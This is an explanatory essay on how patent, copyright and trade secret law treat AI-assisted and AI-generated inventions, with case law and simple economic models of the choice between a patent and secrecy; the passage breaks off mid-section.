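# Patents, Trade Secrets and the Incentive to Innovate with AI When Intellectual Property Protection Weakens

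## Patents, copyright, trade secrets and production know-how

Intellectual property law gives people and firms some control over knowledge they have produced, such as an invention, a text, a program or a recipe. The most important branches for technology are patents, copyright and trade secrets. Patent and copyright law generally require a human inventor or author, but trade secret law does not. This difference matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems design molecules, write software and work out production methods. A firm that leaves such work to AI may be unable to get a patent or a copyright on the result. How the firm would respond, and whether it would still pay for the work, depends on what each kind of protection does.

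### Why copying matters

Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a ceramic coating that lets turbine blades run hotter without cracking. A competitor buys a blade, has a laboratory analyse the coating, and spends $1 million bringing out its own version. Both companies now have the same production costs, and competition pushes the price down towards them. The competitor has to earn back $1 million from sales at that price, while the original company has to earn back $10 million. A company that foresees this will not spend the $10 million, even if the coating would be worth far more to turbine operators.

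Appropriability is economists' term for how much of the return on an innovation the innovator can capture before rivals copy it. In their research review, *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property*, Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2014) explain that low appropriability is the usual economic argument for patents. But they add that imitation is sometimes expensive even for a rival that already has the knowledge, and that firms do innovate without legal exclusivity. If copying the coating took four years and $9 million, the original company might earn its money back simply by being first. Any legal right should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the head start a firm would have anyway.

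### Patents

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, given in return for publishing how the invention works. A firm has to apply for a patent, and a patent office (in the United States, the Patent and Trademark Office, or USPTO) checks that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the right ends 20 years after the filing date. If the invention is a process, the owner can also stop others from selling or importing products made by it.

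An inventor must disclose an invention in exchange for a patent. The U.S. Code's *Specification* requires a description complete enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. Other firms can then avoid repeating the research, and can imitate the invention quickly once the patent expires.

A patent is strong because it can be enforced even against a rival that discovers the same thing independently. But a competitor can design around it by reading the patent and looking for a composition that falls just outside the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner controls. A patent also applies only in the country that granted it.

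### Copyright

Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying an original expression, such as text, images or code, but not the idea behind it. The right arises without an application when the author writes down or records the work, although the owner of an American work must register it before suing in the United States. In the United States and the European Union, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. For works that employees write for American companies, the term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner. The owner does not have to publish the work, and someone who independently writes the same lines does not infringe.

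Copyright is worth very little to the coating company. It covers the wording of the furnace manual and the code of the control program, but not the ideas in them, so a competitor can read the manual and run its own furnace at the same temperatures without infringing the copyright. A software company gains much more from copyright, because the expression it protects is a large part of the product.

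### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A 2024 guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, adds that the value must come from the secrecy. Protection begins immediately and can last indefinitely, as long as the information still meets these conditions. No office registers trade secrets, so the holder pays no registration fees but does pay for safeguards such as passwords, locked doors and confidentiality agreements. Whether these steps are reasonable depends on the size of the firm and the value of the information. In court, the holder must prove that the information was a trade secret.

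Trade secret protection covers only theft and breach of confidence, including use by a third party who knew, or should have known, that the information was obtained in one of these ways. The U.S. Code expressly allows competitors to discover the information independently or to reverse engineer it, which means studying a product to work out how it is made or how it works. A competitor may therefore lawfully dissolve a coating in acid and measure what is in it. If the competitor then publishes the result, the information is no longer secret and the owner loses trade secret protection against everyone.

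### The coating and the furnace schedule

The coating is a product invention, a new thing that buyers can examine. To make it, the company follows a furnace schedule that specifies how fast to heat the blade, how long to hold it at which temperature, in what gas, and how slowly to cool it. The schedule is a process invention, a new way of making something, and it can stay inside the factory. The crystal structure of a finished blade may give some clues to the schedule, but many schedules would fit those clues, and a competitor would crack many blades testing them.

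WIPO advises that information anyone can easily get from a product on the market is hard to protect as a secret, while a process carried out on the firm's own premises is a good candidate for secrecy. A patent on a temperature schedule, for example, would disclose it to every competitor, and to enforce the patent the company would have to find out what temperatures those competitors were using in their own plants.

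The schedule is only part of what the company knows. Production know-how is knowledge of how to make a product reliably and cheaply, including settings, recipes, sequences, failed attempts and workers' skill. Some of it is recorded, such as the company's log of forty schedules that ruined the blades. WIPO counts such "negative" information as a possible trade secret, since a competitor who had it could avoid the same mistakes. Other know-how is unrecorded. An experienced operator can tell from the colour of the glow that a batch is going wrong and correct it, but could not write down the rule for doing so.

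Know-how is not a legal right in itself. The patent lawyer Jorda points out in *Trade Secret Licensing* that it is protected only if it meets the conditions for a trade secret. This is hard to judge when the know-how is in people's heads. Under *Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, an American federal appeals court, facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, as distinct from the employee's personal skills. An operator who moves to a competitor therefore may not pass on secret process temperatures, but may use a trained eye in the new job. Employers sometimes try to prevent this with contracts that forbid working for a competitor, which many jurisdictions prohibit or limit. Unwritten skill is therefore hard to steal by hacking, but a competitor can acquire it by hiring the employee.

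### Patenting one and hiding the other

The company can, within limits, patent the coating and keep the schedule secret. Jorda recommends this combination, with patents for the invention and secrecy for the know-how around it. But the patent must explain at least one way to make the coating, or it is invalid. The company might publish a slow schedule that works but wastes a third of the blades, and keep secret the one it uses.

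American law formally forbids even that. Inventors must disclose the "best mode", the best way they know of carrying out the invention when they file. In a 1987 case, *Spectra-Physics v. Coherent*, a laser maker had patented a design with metal cups fixed to a ceramic tube without detailing its preferred way of brazing them on. The court held the patent invalid. The case is close to that of the furnace schedule, but it would end differently today, because since September 2011 the U.S. Code has not allowed anyone to defeat a patent on this ground. The duty remains, but examiners can hardly enforce it. *The Best Mode Requirement* (2017), a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners, tells them to assume that inventors have complied unless there is evidence to the contrary, and describes proper rejections as extremely rare. In *Best Mode Trade Secrets*, the law professors Love and Seaman expected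 patent owners to respond by routinely claiming both a patent and a trade secret on the same invention. The duty has never covered what the company learns about its furnace after the filing date.

Switching from secrecy to a patent later is harder. The chemical company Celanese used a secret process to make an artificial sweetener, which it sold in the United States. It applied for patents on the process more than a year after those sales began. In *Celanese International Corporation v. ITC*, Judge Reyna (2024) held the patent claims invalid because of the earlier sales, even though they had revealed nothing about the process. The opinion repeats a rule from 1946 that an inventor must be content with "either secrecy, or legal monopoly". The coating company therefore has about a year from its first sales to decide whether to patent the schedule.

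If a company keeps its schedule secret, a competitor may find the same schedule and patent it. The U.S. Code's *Defense to infringement based on prior commercial use* protects the company if it began using the schedule commercially at least a year before the competitor filed. The company can then keep using its schedule, but it cannot stop the competitor from using it too.

### How protection for AI output can weaken

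Now let an AI system design the coating, or the schedule, or both. Protection can weaken in three ways, and they have different consequences.

A patent office or a court may decide that no human contributed enough to the invention and refuse protection. Once the company sells its blades, competitors can then analyse the coating and copy it, and the company has no claim against them. The schedule may still be protected as a trade secret, because the definition of a trade secret covers information and the care taken with it and doesn't mention an inventor. The legal scholar Sprankling observes in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that an invention without sufficient human involvement falls into the public domain unless trade secret law covers it.

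Even after the company gets its patent, it may not know whether the patent will hold up in court. Years later, a competitor in a lawsuit may argue that the engineer named as inventor merely approved what the software proposed. The competitor would have to prove this, but the risk lowers the patent's value from the first day. The disclosure is permanent even if the patent fails. Disclosing the coating reveals little, because buyers could have analysed it anyway, but disclosing the schedule could give away the company's entire advantage. Doubt about inventorship should therefore discourage patents on processes more than patents on products.

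*Easier copying.* Here the legal rights stay the same, but AI makes them easier to get around. A competitor's system can propose thousands of compositions just outside the patent claims. It may also be able to infer a short list of likely schedules from the crystal structure and the published literature. Information that outsiders can readily ascertain by proper means is not a trade secret, and Sprankling argues that AI will make more information readily ascertainable. One of his examples is a fireworks seller's list of possible customers. A court had found that outsiders could not readily ascertain the list because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls, but an AI system might now produce such a list quickly.

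When legal protection is refused or in doubt, patents and copyright are weakened, but firms can still rely on secrecy. Easier copying weakens secrecy too. We can therefore learn a good deal about the effects of refusal from a country that had no patents, but rather little about a world in which patents exist and competitors design around them.

### Three claims to test

People who worry about weaker protection for AI output make three predictions, and any of them could be true without the others.

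The first is that firms would shift to secrecy, which assumes that they have a choice. The company cannot hide a coating that it sells, and it already hides the schedule, which is consistent with surveys in which most firms rate secrecy above patents. A shift can come only from inventions that firms now patent but could have kept secret. The number of such inventions probably differs a lot from one industry to the next.

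They also predict that firms would invest less in innovation. Whether that happens depends on how much of the return came from legal exclusivity, how much came from the head start, and how much the research costs. If AI cuts the $10 million cost to $2 million, the company needs much less protection to recover its investment.

Finally, they expect the harm to be greatest in pharmaceuticals. A medicine is almost purely a product invention. A chemist can identify the active molecule in a pill, and the original maker spent most of its money finding out whether the medicine works. A manufacturer whose advantage lies in a difficult process would lose less.

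Much of the evidence on these claims comes from new laws or court rulings that affected some firms but not others. Researchers usually analyze it with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if research spending falls by 8 percent among coating makers who lose their patents and by 3 percent among alloy makers who keep theirs, the estimated effect is a fall of 5 percentage points. The method works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the new law or ruling, which nobody can observe directly.

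## What the law protects when AI did the inventing or the writing

All three predictions assume that AI output gets less legal protection than human work. This is true in most countries when nobody contributed anything creative to the output. But for most of what firms make with AI, an engineer or programmer sets the task, chooses among the results and changes some of them. Lawyers call such output AI-assisted if a person contributed enough to count as inventor or author, and AI-generated if nobody did. American law is fairly clear about AI-generated output, but much less clear about how much a person must contribute for the output to count as AI-assisted.

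### Who counts as an inventor in the United States

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, said that an AI system he developed had made two inventions without human help. He applied for patents naming the system as the inventor, and the USPTO treated the applications as incomplete. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for American patent cases, agreed with the office. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that normally refers to a human being. Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the court held that policy could not override the wording. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, the ruling is settled law nationwide.

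The judges expressly left open what happens when a person invents something with the help of AI. The USPTO has given two different answers to that question.

The US patent office's guidance of February 2024 required at least one person to contribute significantly to every claim of the patent. The office borrowed its test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a case about joint inventors. The person's contribution had to be significant, more than trivial compared with the whole invention, and more than an explanation of what the field already knew. If someone met this test, the office could grant the patent even if the AI system had done things that would have made a human a co-inventor. Writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution to a specific problem might be enough, but giving the system only a "general goal or research plan" was not.

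In November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools and applies the same standard to every invention, whether or not anyone used AI. The joint-inventor test now applies only between people. The ordinary test for inventorship is still conception, which requires a person to have formed an idea of the complete invention that is definite and permanent enough that making it work takes only ordinary skill.

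As written, the conception test is the stricter rule. Suppose an engineer works out that turbine blades crack because they cool too fast at one point, and an AI system works out the right cooling rate and gas. In 2024 the engineer's part would probably have been enough. Under the conception test, somebody must have had the whole idea in mind, and it is unclear whether the engineer may get part of it from AI. The guidance allows inventors to use AI to "generate ideas", which suggests that the engineer may. But the Congressional Research Service finds that the new approach is arguably less clear than the old one when AI supplies some or all of the core idea.

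In practice the new rule is looser, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The law professor Dennis Crouch argues in *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy* that this effectively repudiates *Thaler*, since an applicant needs only a person close to the invention who is willing to sign the oath. He expects that "someone will always be willing to step forward". Crouch also saw problems in the 2024 guidance, which allowed patents without complete human inventorship, but he says it at least gave the office a standard to consider.

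If examiners do not ask what the AI did, the first to ask will usually be a competitor accused of infringement, who can demand the patent owner's development records. The guidance does not bind the judge who then decides the issue, and a future administration could withdraw it, as this one withdrew the previous guidance.

### A missing inventor and two lost patents

An April 2026 ruling has made patent lawyers more nervous about naming the wrong inventor. The case concerned ready-made panels of vertical cable railing. The owner of Fortress, which sells them, had the idea, and an employee sketched a design. The cables in the prototype rotated when tightened. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes that went into the final product. Fortress named only its owner and its employee on the patents.

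In 2021 Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement. Digger learned about Lin and Huang during the lawsuit, and Fortress conceded that they were coinventors. Fortress found Lin and added him to the patents, but it could not find Huang, who had left his job in 2016 without giving an address.

American law lets a court correct the list of inventors on a patent only after notice and a hearing for "all parties concerned". In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, Judge Lourie (2026) held that Huang, an omitted inventor, was such a party, because inventorship has legal, financial and ownership consequences that an inventor has a right to contest. Lourie rejected Fortress's argument that Huang was not concerned because being named could only benefit him. Fortress also argued that naming one true inventor was enough, but the statute defines the inventor of a joint invention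 as all the individuals collectively. The court held that a patent is invalid if it lists the wrong inventors and nobody can lawfully correct it, and Fortress lost both patents.

Both omitted inventors were human, and the opinion does not discuss AI contributions. Lawyers extend it to AI because they think an owner would have even less chance of correcting the mistake. The law firm Crowell's *Who Invented That?* (2026) imagines a lawsuit in which records show that AI, not the named engineer, conceived the entire invention. Fortress could perhaps have saved its patents by finding Huang, but the patent owner in Crowell's example could not fix the problem by naming the AI, because the law does not allow an AI system to be an inventor. Crowell therefore advises defendants to seek evidence about the use of AI.

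The argument is sound as far as it goes, but *Fortress Iron* adds little to it, because if a patent requires a human inventor and there was none, the patent should fail anyway. Some lawyers read the ruling more broadly. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the American law firm Nixon Peabody, describes a "poison pill" scenario in which one claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people conceived. This is more doubtful, because Fortress had left out a real inventor. An AI system cannot be an inventor, so a patent that does not name it leaves nobody out, and the engineer who conceived the other claims is correctly listed. American courts also generally judge validity claim by claim, so a court could strike out the claim without a human inventor and keep the rest.

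Competitors would also have trouble proving their case, because they need clear and convincing evidence that the named inventor did not conceive the invention. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) points out that a record too thin to show who had the idea cannot rule out the named inventor. That difficulty helps the patent owner in court, but not in a negotiation, where a potential buyer or licensee can offer less for a patent with a doubtful history.

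More records do not necessarily help the owner. A prompt such as "propose a mechanism that resists rotation during installation" proves that the engineer had a goal, but suggests that they did not yet have a solution. Choosing among the system's proposals is better evidence if the engineer can explain why one would work and the others would not. But firms tend to keep the chosen design and throw away the alternatives, which are the best evidence of that judgement.

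So far these are lawyers' predictions. In mid-November 2026, 商傳媒 reported that judges had not yet taken a position on the USPTO's approach, and no court appears to have decided since then whether an AI contribution invalidates a patent. Congress could remove the question, for instance by adopting a proposal to let owners file without naming inventors.

### Copyright in pictures, text and code

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his software as the author. The Copyright Office refused his 2018 application in 2022. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Dunning, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*, quote the appeals court's rule that a human being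 must have authored the work "in the first instance". Schneider (2026) reports in *The Final Word?* that the Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026. Declining review leaves the appeals court's decision in place but is not a ruling on the law.

Because Thaler had acknowledged that the software created the picture autonomously, the judges did not have to decide how much a human must contribute.

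In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). As an example, the office had an image generator draw a cat in a robe reading a newspaper. The system filled in some details itself, such as a hand and the clothes under the robe, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. The office also compared the argument for users who revise their prompts many times to the claim that hard work alone earns a copyright, which the Supreme Court has rejected.

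A person can still own part of the result. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can cover AI output where a human author determined enough of the expression, for example by feeding in a drawing that remains visible in the output, or by arranging and modifying the output creatively. The conclusion about prompts could change as the systems improve, because it depends on how well users can control them.

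*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case before a federal court in Colorado, tests the Copyright Office's position. Jason Allen made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, edited it in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software, and won a prize at the state fair. He told the office he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times. The law firm Reed Smith notes that he declined to reveal the specific prompts, citing confidentiality. The office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney generated. He refused, the office rejected the application, and he sued in September 2024.

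Allen's side compares Midjourney to a camera, whose users get copyright in their photographs, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), his lawyers add that nobody accuses him of copying and that the work is hardly ordinary, since it won the competition. The camera comparison is a serious one, because photographers do not draw the details either. But they choose the subject, the angle and the moment, and the camera records what is there, whereas Allen described what he wanted and picked from what Midjourney produced. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that supplying ideas and choosing a favourite do not make someone an author, however much effort they take.

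Artificial Inventor's page on the case, *Allen v Perlmutter*, showed no ruling at the end of August 2026. Even a decision for the Copyright Office might not set the general threshold for human authorship that firms would like. The office is asking the judge to defer to its factual findings on Allen's application, and the judge could uphold the refusal as reasonable without setting a threshold.

Under the U.S. Copyright Office's view, a programmer who describes a function and accepts the code AI generates has no copyright in that code. A programmer who rewrites half of it has copyright in the rewritten half, and perhaps in how the pieces fit together. Anyone who lawfully gets hold of the program could copy the rest. A software company can still register the program, but it has to disclaim AI-generated material that is more than trivial. The disclaimer can be brief and general, so it won't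 show competitors which lines they are free to copy. By January 2025, the office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it put the number of registered works made using AI in the thousands.

### Europe, Britain, China and Japan

Thaler filed his patent applications in many countries. The European Patent Office and appeal courts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand held that only a human can be an inventor. South Africa granted him a patent, but its law does not define "inventor" and its patent office does not examine the substance of applications. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against him in January 2025, and China's patent office also accepts only human inventors.

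Under these rulings, a person who uses AI may still qualify as the inventor. Britain's Supreme Court remarked in 2023 that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used the system as a sophisticated tool. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 2024 and let him name himself as the inventor who had caused the system to generate the invention.

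Europe and the United States differ more in how they treat a patent that names the wrong inventor. The European Patent Office does not check whether the named inventor is correct, and competitors cannot use a mistake as grounds for opposing the patent there. In the United States, the same mistake can invalidate the patent. If the coating company names an engineer who only approved the AI's proposal, its American patent is more at risk than its European one.

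Countries disagree more about copyright. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free and creative choices. That standard excludes purely AI-generated output and leaves national courts to decide whether a user's prompts involve enough creative choice for the output to qualify.

Since 1988, British law has given copyright in computer-generated works with no human author to the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work. The copyright lasts 50 years from when the work was made. As written, the rule covers much of what AI systems now produce, but courts have rarely applied it. It also fits badly with the requirement that a work be original, because judges now define originality in terms of a human author's choices. In December 2024 the government began consulting the public on whether to abolish the rule.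 A firm should therefore not rely on it for work that it expects to sell for decades.

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright protection to an image that a man had made with the generator Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. The American Copyright Office would probably have refused him. Later Chinese decisions have gone against users who could not document their creative choices. Such an image might also qualify for copyright in Japan, where the Agency for Cultural Affairs judges each case by factors such as how detailed the instructions were and whether the user revised them after seeing the results.

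### Why trade secrets need no inventor, and who owns them

The American Constitution lets Congress give "Authors and Inventors" exclusive rights in their writings and discoveries, so patent and copyright statutes have to identify an author or inventor. Congress based the federal trade secret statute on its power over commerce instead. That statute forbids conduct such as theft, which is equally wrong whether a person or a machine produced the stolen information. Courts have long protected customer lists and records of failed experiments as trade secrets, though nobody invented them in the patent sense.

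The rule is much the same abroad. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect secret information that a person or company lawfully controls. It does not mention who created the information.

Someone must still own a trade secret to sue over it. An employee who invents something is its first owner, and the employment contract usually transfers ownership to the employer, but when an AI system produces the information, there is no person to be the first owner. European Union law avoids this problem by defining the holder as whoever lawfully controls the secret. In the United States, the owner is the person or entity with "rightful legal or equitable title" to the secret, or a licence in it, and the statute does not explain how title arises. The natural answer is that a company owns what its systems produce from its data, much as it owns the readings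 from its instruments.

Disputes are more likely when several parties contributed to the work. A consultant may run the AI system for the company, or two companies may pool their data. An employee who wrote the prompts may leave and claim the result as personal knowledge. Many contracts assign to the company any invention that the employee or consultant "makes" or "conceives", and the other side could argue that this wording does not cover what the software conceived. A company can prevent this argument by writing contracts that also cover information its systems generate.

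The AI provider could also claim rights in the output, but its claim is weak where its terms give those rights to customers, as OpenAI's do. OpenAI also warns that other customers may receive similar output. Owning a secret does not stop the provider's system from generating the same answer for a competitor. Using public AI tools can also endanger secrecy, because the user gives information to an outsider.

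### One furnace schedule, made in two ways

An engineer at the company that coats turbine blades asks an AI system for a furnace schedule that will not crack the blades, and types nothing else. The system returns a list of heating rates, temperatures and holding times. The engineer runs the schedule without changes, and the blades do not crack.

The USPTO would probably accept the engineer as inventor, since it presumes that named inventors are the real ones. If the schedule is new and not obvious, the company may get its patent. But the patent would be weak in court, because the request contained only a goal and running a furnace according to a list takes ordinary skill. Copyright adds no protection, since here it would not cover even the AI's wording.

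Trade secret law protects this schedule on the same terms as one that took ten years to develop. But a competitor can type the same request and is free to use whatever schedule comes back. If any engineer in the field could get the schedule that way, a court may find it too readily ascertainable to be a trade secret. Losing protection would then do the company little harm, because it spent little on developing the schedule.

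Now suppose the engineer first studies the company's log of forty failed schedules and notices that the cracks start near one temperature, where the coating and the metal shrink at different rates. The engineer writes a two-page brief that calls for a pause in the cooling just above that temperature, and asks the system how long the pause should be. The system proposes twelve schedules. The engineer tries four, and all four crack the blades. The engineer realises from the pattern of the cracks that the gas has to change during the pause. A fifth run with that change succeeds.

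A patent claim to the pause combined with the change of gas would be much stronger, because the engineer thought of both. The idea was incomplete until the last test, but that matters little because courts accept that conception and the first successful trial can sometimes coincide. Tests that only confirmed the system's proposal would not have made the engineer an inventor, since they take only ordinary skill. A separate claim to the exact length of the pause would be easier to challenge, because the system calculated it. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody advises making sure that every claim has at least one human inventor. Copyright would cover the engineer's brief, the test report and any part of the control program that the engineer wrote, but still not the schedule.

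Trade secret law would protect the schedule, the brief, the log and the results of the four failed runs. A competitor without the log could not write the same brief, so this secret should last longer than the one from the short request.

The company therefore has a real choice between a solid patent and a lasting secret only for the schedule that came from the detailed brief. If it chooses the patent, it should keep the brief, the twelve proposals and its reasons for rejecting the ones that failed, because it may need them to prove who had the idea. These records also contain much of its production know-how. Allen could decline to show the Copyright Office his prompts, but a patent owner in a lawsuit usually has to give such records to the other side, although the court can restrict who sees them.

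## Economic models of the choice between a patent and a secret

When the company that coats turbine blades decides whether to patent its furnace schedule, it has to guess how long each option would keep the schedule exclusive. A patent expires on a known date but may fail in court before then, while a secret can last indefinitely but may leak at any time. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s and still disagree about which inventions firms will keep secret. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates most of the factors they describe.

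### A simple calculation

Suppose an invention earns π = $1 million a year until somebody copies it, and nothing after that. The interest rate r is 5 percent, so a dollar of profit t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. A patent lasts T = 20 years and has a chance q of holding up. If it fails, it is worth nothing from the first day. Adding up the discounted profits gives:

Value of the patent = q × π × (1 − e^(−rT))/r = q × $12.6 million

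Secrets leak, or rivals work them out, at a yearly rate h. The chance that a secret has survived t years is e^(−ht), so h acts like an addition to the interest rate:

Value of the secret = π/(r + h)

If h is 0.05 for a process inside a factory and 0.5 for a product that anyone can buy and take apart, the process stays secret for 20 years on average and the product for two years.

| | Process (h = 0.05) | Product (h = 0.5) |
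|---|---|---|
| Value as a secret | $10.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Value with a patent, q = 0.8 | $10.1 million | $10.1 million |
| Value with a patent, q = 0.3 | $3.8 million | $3.8 million |
| The firm prefers secrecy once q is below | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Now suppose that doubts about who invented AI-designed technology lower q from 0.8 to 0.3. The firm stops patenting the process and keeps it secret instead, and the value of the process falls only from $10.1 million to $10.0 million. The firm still patents the product, because even a weak patent is worth more than a secret that lasts two years, but the product's value falls from $10.1 million to $3.8 million. The firm loses most where it does not switch to secrecy, so a fall in patenting is a poor measure of the loss.

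Whether the firm still does the research depends on its cost. At a development cost of $5 million, both projects are worth funding when q is 0.8, but only the process is when q is 0.3. If AI cuts the cost to $1.5 million, the firm funds both again, even with the weak patent.

But AI may also help rivals work out the process. If that raises the process's h to 0.5, its secret is worth only $1.8 million. The firm would then go back to patenting if a patent on a hidden process were as easy to enforce as one on a product, because the patent would be worth $3.8 million. Patents on hidden processes are usually harder to enforce, however. With q at 0.1, the patent would be worth $1.3 million, so the firm would keep the process secret and barely recover the $1.5 million it spent.

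The calculation ignores filing costs, which matter most for small inventions. It assumes the firm earns no profit after the patent expires or fails, although a head start and loyal customers are often worth something. It also assumes that rivals do not react to what the firm does, and that the firm must choose between a patent and a secret, when it could often use both. Each of the main papers in this field addresses at least one of these omissions.

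### Inventors who turn down a patent

In 1974 the US Supreme Court thought the possibility that an inventor who could get a patent would rely on secrecy was "remote indeed" (quoted in Hall and colleagues). Friedman, Landes and Posner disagreed in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (1991), describing three inventors who would choose secrecy or have to rely on it.

An inventor may prefer secrecy if the invention has modest value. A patent costs much the same whatever the invention is worth, while a minor secret needs little guarding because few people would try to steal it. An inventor may also prefer secrecy if they expect nobody else to make the invention until long after a patent would have expired. In the calculation above, a secret that lasts more than about 34 years on average is worth more than a patent that is certain to be upheld.

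The last inventor cannot get a patent, perhaps because the patent office thinks the invention is obvious, but believes that rivals will need years to find it. If the inventor keeps it secret, it will earn little if the office was right and someone else makes the invention within a year, but roughly what a patent would have paid if nobody does.

A firm whose AI system made an invention without enough human help is in much the same position, although its patent fails for a different reason. The harder the invention is to reproduce, the more the firm still gains from secrecy.

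### Why the law allows reverse engineering

Trade secret law punishes a rival who bribes an employee but not one who buys the product and takes it apart. Friedman and colleagues explain the difference mainly by how much each method would lead the owner to spend on protecting the secret. If theft were legal, firms would divide tasks among more workers so that each knew less, or hire relatives they trusted even if they were incompetent. In one of their examples, a competitor hired a pilot to photograph a du Pont chemical plant under construction. A court held that this violated du Pont's rights, even though the plane had not trespassed. Had the court decided otherwise, companies in du Pont's position might have put expensive temporary roofs over their building sites.

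A ban on reverse engineering would also save some of the money firms now spend making their products harder to analyse. Friedman and colleagues give two reasons for allowing reverse engineering anyway. Courts would find it hard to distinguish it from independent research, and a rival who takes a product apart often learns enough to improve it. Every firm in an industry both produces information and uses that of others, so firms might well agree in advance to let each other reverse engineer their products. Friedman and colleagues also note that reverse engineering is expensive, which limits how much a rival can benefit from the inventor's work.

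AI threatens this last point most. If software can infer a recipe from a sample in an afternoon, the cost of copying no longer protects the inventor much, although the other two reasons still hold. Besen and Raskind (1991) called themselves less sanguine than the authors about the law's efficiency and wanted more empirical work before accepting either view.

### What rivals learn from a patent

Rivals can learn from a patent how an invention works, and they may also learn whether the market is worth entering. *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms* (Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski, 1985) models an innovator that knows better than its rivals how much an imitator could earn. The patent does not necessarily keep imitators out, because a rival can bring out a similar product without infringing.

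If innovators patented everything, including the inventions most worth imitating, rivals would enter the market when they saw a patent. In the model, innovators therefore leave inventions unpatented often enough that a patent signals that imitation would probably be unprofitable. Rivals stay out when they see a patent and otherwise imitate. The more profitable a competing product is likely to be, the less often innovators patent. Firms therefore have a reason to leave some inventions unpatented even if patents are free.

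Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, thought that this model fits strong patents best, because nobody in it copies a patented invention outright. In their own model, a competitor can copy one and risk a lawsuit. One firm has found a cheaper way to make a product, and only that firm knows how much cheaper. It wants its competitor to know that its costs are low, because the competitor will then plan to produce less. Any firm could claim to have low costs, so this one has to prove it by disclosing part of its method, which the competitor can then use. If the firm has a patent, the competitor may have to pay damages for using it.

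Suppose the old method costs $80 a unit, no buyer would pay more than $100, and a copier can expect to pay 10 percent of its revenue in damages. Anton and Yao's formulas then divide inventions into three ranges:

- If the new method costs more than about $72, the firm patents it and discloses everything. The competitor does not copy, since the saving is too small to justify the damages. A weak patent protects a small invention as well as a strong one would.
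- If the new method costs between about $52 and $72, the firm patents it but holds part of it back. A firm with a cost of $60, for instance, discloses enough for the competitor to produce at about $67. The competitor copies, and the expected damages work like a licence fee set by the courts.
- If the new method costs less than about $52, the firm does without a patent and relies mainly on secrecy.

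The firm in the last range gives up the damages because it can then disclose less. Near the $52 boundary, a firm that patents has to disclose enough to bring the competitor's cost down to about $63. If it waives the patent, it only has to bring that cost down to about $72. The waiver itself helps to prove that the firm's costs are very low, because only such a firm could afford to let others use its disclosures for free.

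Anton and Yao suggest that the Ford Motor Company may have done something like this. Between 1913 and 1915, Ford let journalists describe its unpatented moving assembly line in detail, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. Competitors could not make the system work from the articles alone, but they did learn that Ford's costs were extremely low.

In Anton and Yao's model, no firm gives up its patent when expected damages exceed a third of the copier's revenue. Expected damages depend on the chance that a court upholds the patent, so doubts about AI inventorship would reduce them. Firms would then move their largest process improvements from patents to secrecy first. Anton and Yao also raise the possibility that weak patents steer investment towards small inventions, which such patents protect better, but leave this for others to study.

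The result does not depend entirely on hidden costs. Hall and colleagues describe a model by Encaoua and Lefouili in which the imitator knows as much as the innovator, and firms may still keep their most valuable inventions secret. But both models deal with processes, and Hall and colleagues doubt that the results apply to products. A drug company, for example, cannot hide a pill it sells, even if the invention is very large.

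### When a rival makes the same invention

Mosel (2012), in *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection*, reached a different result by adding the cost of patenting and the chance that a rival makes the same invention at the same time, both of which Anton and Yao had left out. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, filed for a patent on the telephone two hours before Elisha Gray did.

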